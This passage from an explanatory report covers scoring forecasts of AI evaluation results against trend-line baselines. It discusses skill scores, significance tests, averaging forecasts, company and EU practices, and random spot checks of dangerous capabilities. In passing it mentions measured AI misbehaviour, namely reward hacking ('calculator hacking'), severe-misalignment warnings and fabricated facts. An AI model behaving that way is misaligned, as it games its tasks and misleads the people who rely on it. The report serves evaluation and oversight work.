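| Mean miss | | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The evaluation's skill score is 1 − 4.8/6.0, or 0.20, which means its mean miss is a fifth smaller than the trend line's. Without the fourth release, the mean miss is 5.25 for the trend line and 5.0 for the evaluation, and the skill score falls to about 0.05. Leaving out the second release instead would raise the score to 0.27.

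The evaluation's overall lead could easily be due to chance. Across the five releases, it was closer by 1 point, further off by 1, closer by 1, closer by 5, and tied. If the two methods were equally good, each of the four nonzero differences could just as well have gone the other way, which gives 16 possible patterns. Four of these favour the evaluation by at least as much as the actual results do, so the probability of a lead at least this large is 1 in 4 under a sign-flip test. Even if the evaluation had been closer on all five releases, the probability would have been 1 in 32, so a developer needs many more releases, or many quantities per release, to establish a modest advantage.

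The fourth release may still justify the evaluation. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 75 or more. The trend line predicted 68 for the fourth model, which would have left the developer unprepared, while the evaluation predicted 81. For the other four releases, both forecasts were on the correct side of the threshold. If each evaluation costs £100,000 and being unprepared costs £2 million, the developer spent £500,000 on five evaluations and avoided a £2 million loss. The skill score doesn't reflect this saving, because it counts a 5-point improvement the same whether or not it moves the forecast across the threshold. But the developer couldn't have known that the fourth release would be the surprise, so the saving depends on evaluating every release.

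The 13-point gap between the two forecasts was also the only one of the five above 10 points. Under the procedure, it would have led to an investigation before the model's full score was known.

### Averaging the two forecasts

In the example, the average of the two forecasts was more accurate than either one. Averaging helps most when the forecasts miss in opposite directions, as in the second release, where one was 4 points too high and the other 5 points too low. It did not help with the fifth release, where both were 6 points too high.

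If neither forecast is systematically too high or too low, the typical error of a plain average is

½ √(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the typical errors of the two forecasts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For two forecasts that each miss by 5 points, the average misses by 3.5 if the errors are unrelated, by 4.3 if the correlation is 0.5, and by 5 if the errors are identical. If one forecast typically misses by 5 points and the other by 10, with unrelated errors, the average misses by 5.6, which is worse than using the better forecast alone.

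Unequal weights would solve that problem if the forecaster knew the errors. But weights estimated from five releases would mostly reflect chance, for the same reason that the 1/N rule is hard to beat in investing. Equal weights are a sensible default unless one forecast is clearly much worse. If the errors are unrelated, the equal-weight average is less accurate than the better forecast alone once the worse forecast's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the other's.

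An average shouldn't replace the two forecasts in the record, though. For the fourth release, the average was closer to the true score than either forecast, but at 74.5 it was half a point below the limit. Anyone who saw only the average would have concluded that no extra safeguards were necessary, and wouldn't have known that the two methods disagreed by 13 points.

### What companies and rules now ask for

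The most direct comparison is in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that describes its simulation as a complement to adversarial testing and says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The post uses the previous model's rates as a baseline, but gives the comparison only for behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation did better. The full paper by Williams and colleagues also reports that the simulation was closer than the baseline in only 3 of the 9 other categories, and that the planned test across all 20 categories found no overall advantage for the simulation (p = 0.66).

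OpenAI has continued to use the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's system card includes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of severe misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is between models, so it can't show whether the simulation predicts real use better than the predecessor's rate would.

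Anthropic publishes its trend line and each model's distance from it, but the Mythos 5.1 card includes no forecast made before the result. Anthropic still uses the line, along with internal measures of the pace of research, to judge whether AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. The company no longer runs some of its older automated research tests, because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. In its outside assessment of the same model, METR also relied mainly on existing information, including 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, and added only a few tests of its own.

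The EU code requires companies that sign it to forecast when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. The code doesn't require them to compare the forecast with a trend line or any other simple rule. According to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the European Commission's AI Office and the signatories discussed in July 2026 how data on real use could complement tests before release. The same data would make it possible to score companies' forecasts, including those that just repeat the previous model's rate.

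### How a comparison goes wrong

A mistake can make a baseline look weaker than it is. Williams and colleagues used the previous model's rates as a baseline, but they copied one incorrectly, as 74 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The new model's rate turned out to be 322.3, so the baseline missed by a factor of 4.4 with the wrong figure and only 1.2 with the right one. The simulation had predicted 127.2, so it looked better only because of the mistake. Before the correction, the simulation was ahead on average across the 20 categories, and afterwards it was slightly behind. The researchers also corrected an error that had weakened their other baseline, the test made of difficult prompts, and the p-value for the simulation's lead over it rose from 0.006 to 0.047. They disclosed both corrections, so readers can see that the result depended on the quality of the baselines.

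Choosing the reference afterwards can have an even larger effect. In the invented example, the developer could have used the previous model's score as the reference for each of releases 2 to 5. That rule misses by 6, 10, 17 and 3 points, an average of 9. The evaluation's skill score is 0.47 against this rule and 0.21 against the trend line on the same four releases. Both numbers are accurate, so a developer who wanted to advertise the evaluation could truthfully report the higher one. Choosing the cases afterwards creates the same problem, and OpenAI's focus on rates that turned out to change a lot has this weakness.

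An average error can also hide the most important miss, as it would with OpenAI's large underestimate of calculator hacking. turntrout suggests giving more weight to more important predictions, such as how a model responds when someone tries to turn it into an autonomous agent. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that average accuracy is no longer enough for general-purpose systems, and that forecasters should predict where a system will fail so people can avoid using it there. A developer can do some of this by reporting the largest miss and the errors on the most dangerous behaviours alongside the average.

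The most serious mistake is to stop running the tests that would show when a simple rule no longer works. Suppose a developer could skip 30 benchmarks because their forecasts have been reliable, but a new training method makes 6 of those forecasts badly wrong. If the developer runs 3 of the 30, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the 6 is about 50 per cent. Running 8 raises the chance to 87 per cent and still saves 22 tests. Random checks suit benchmarks where a late discovery does little harm. For a dangerous ability, a one-in-eight chance of missing the change is too high, and the developer has to test every model for it, however accurate the trend line has been.
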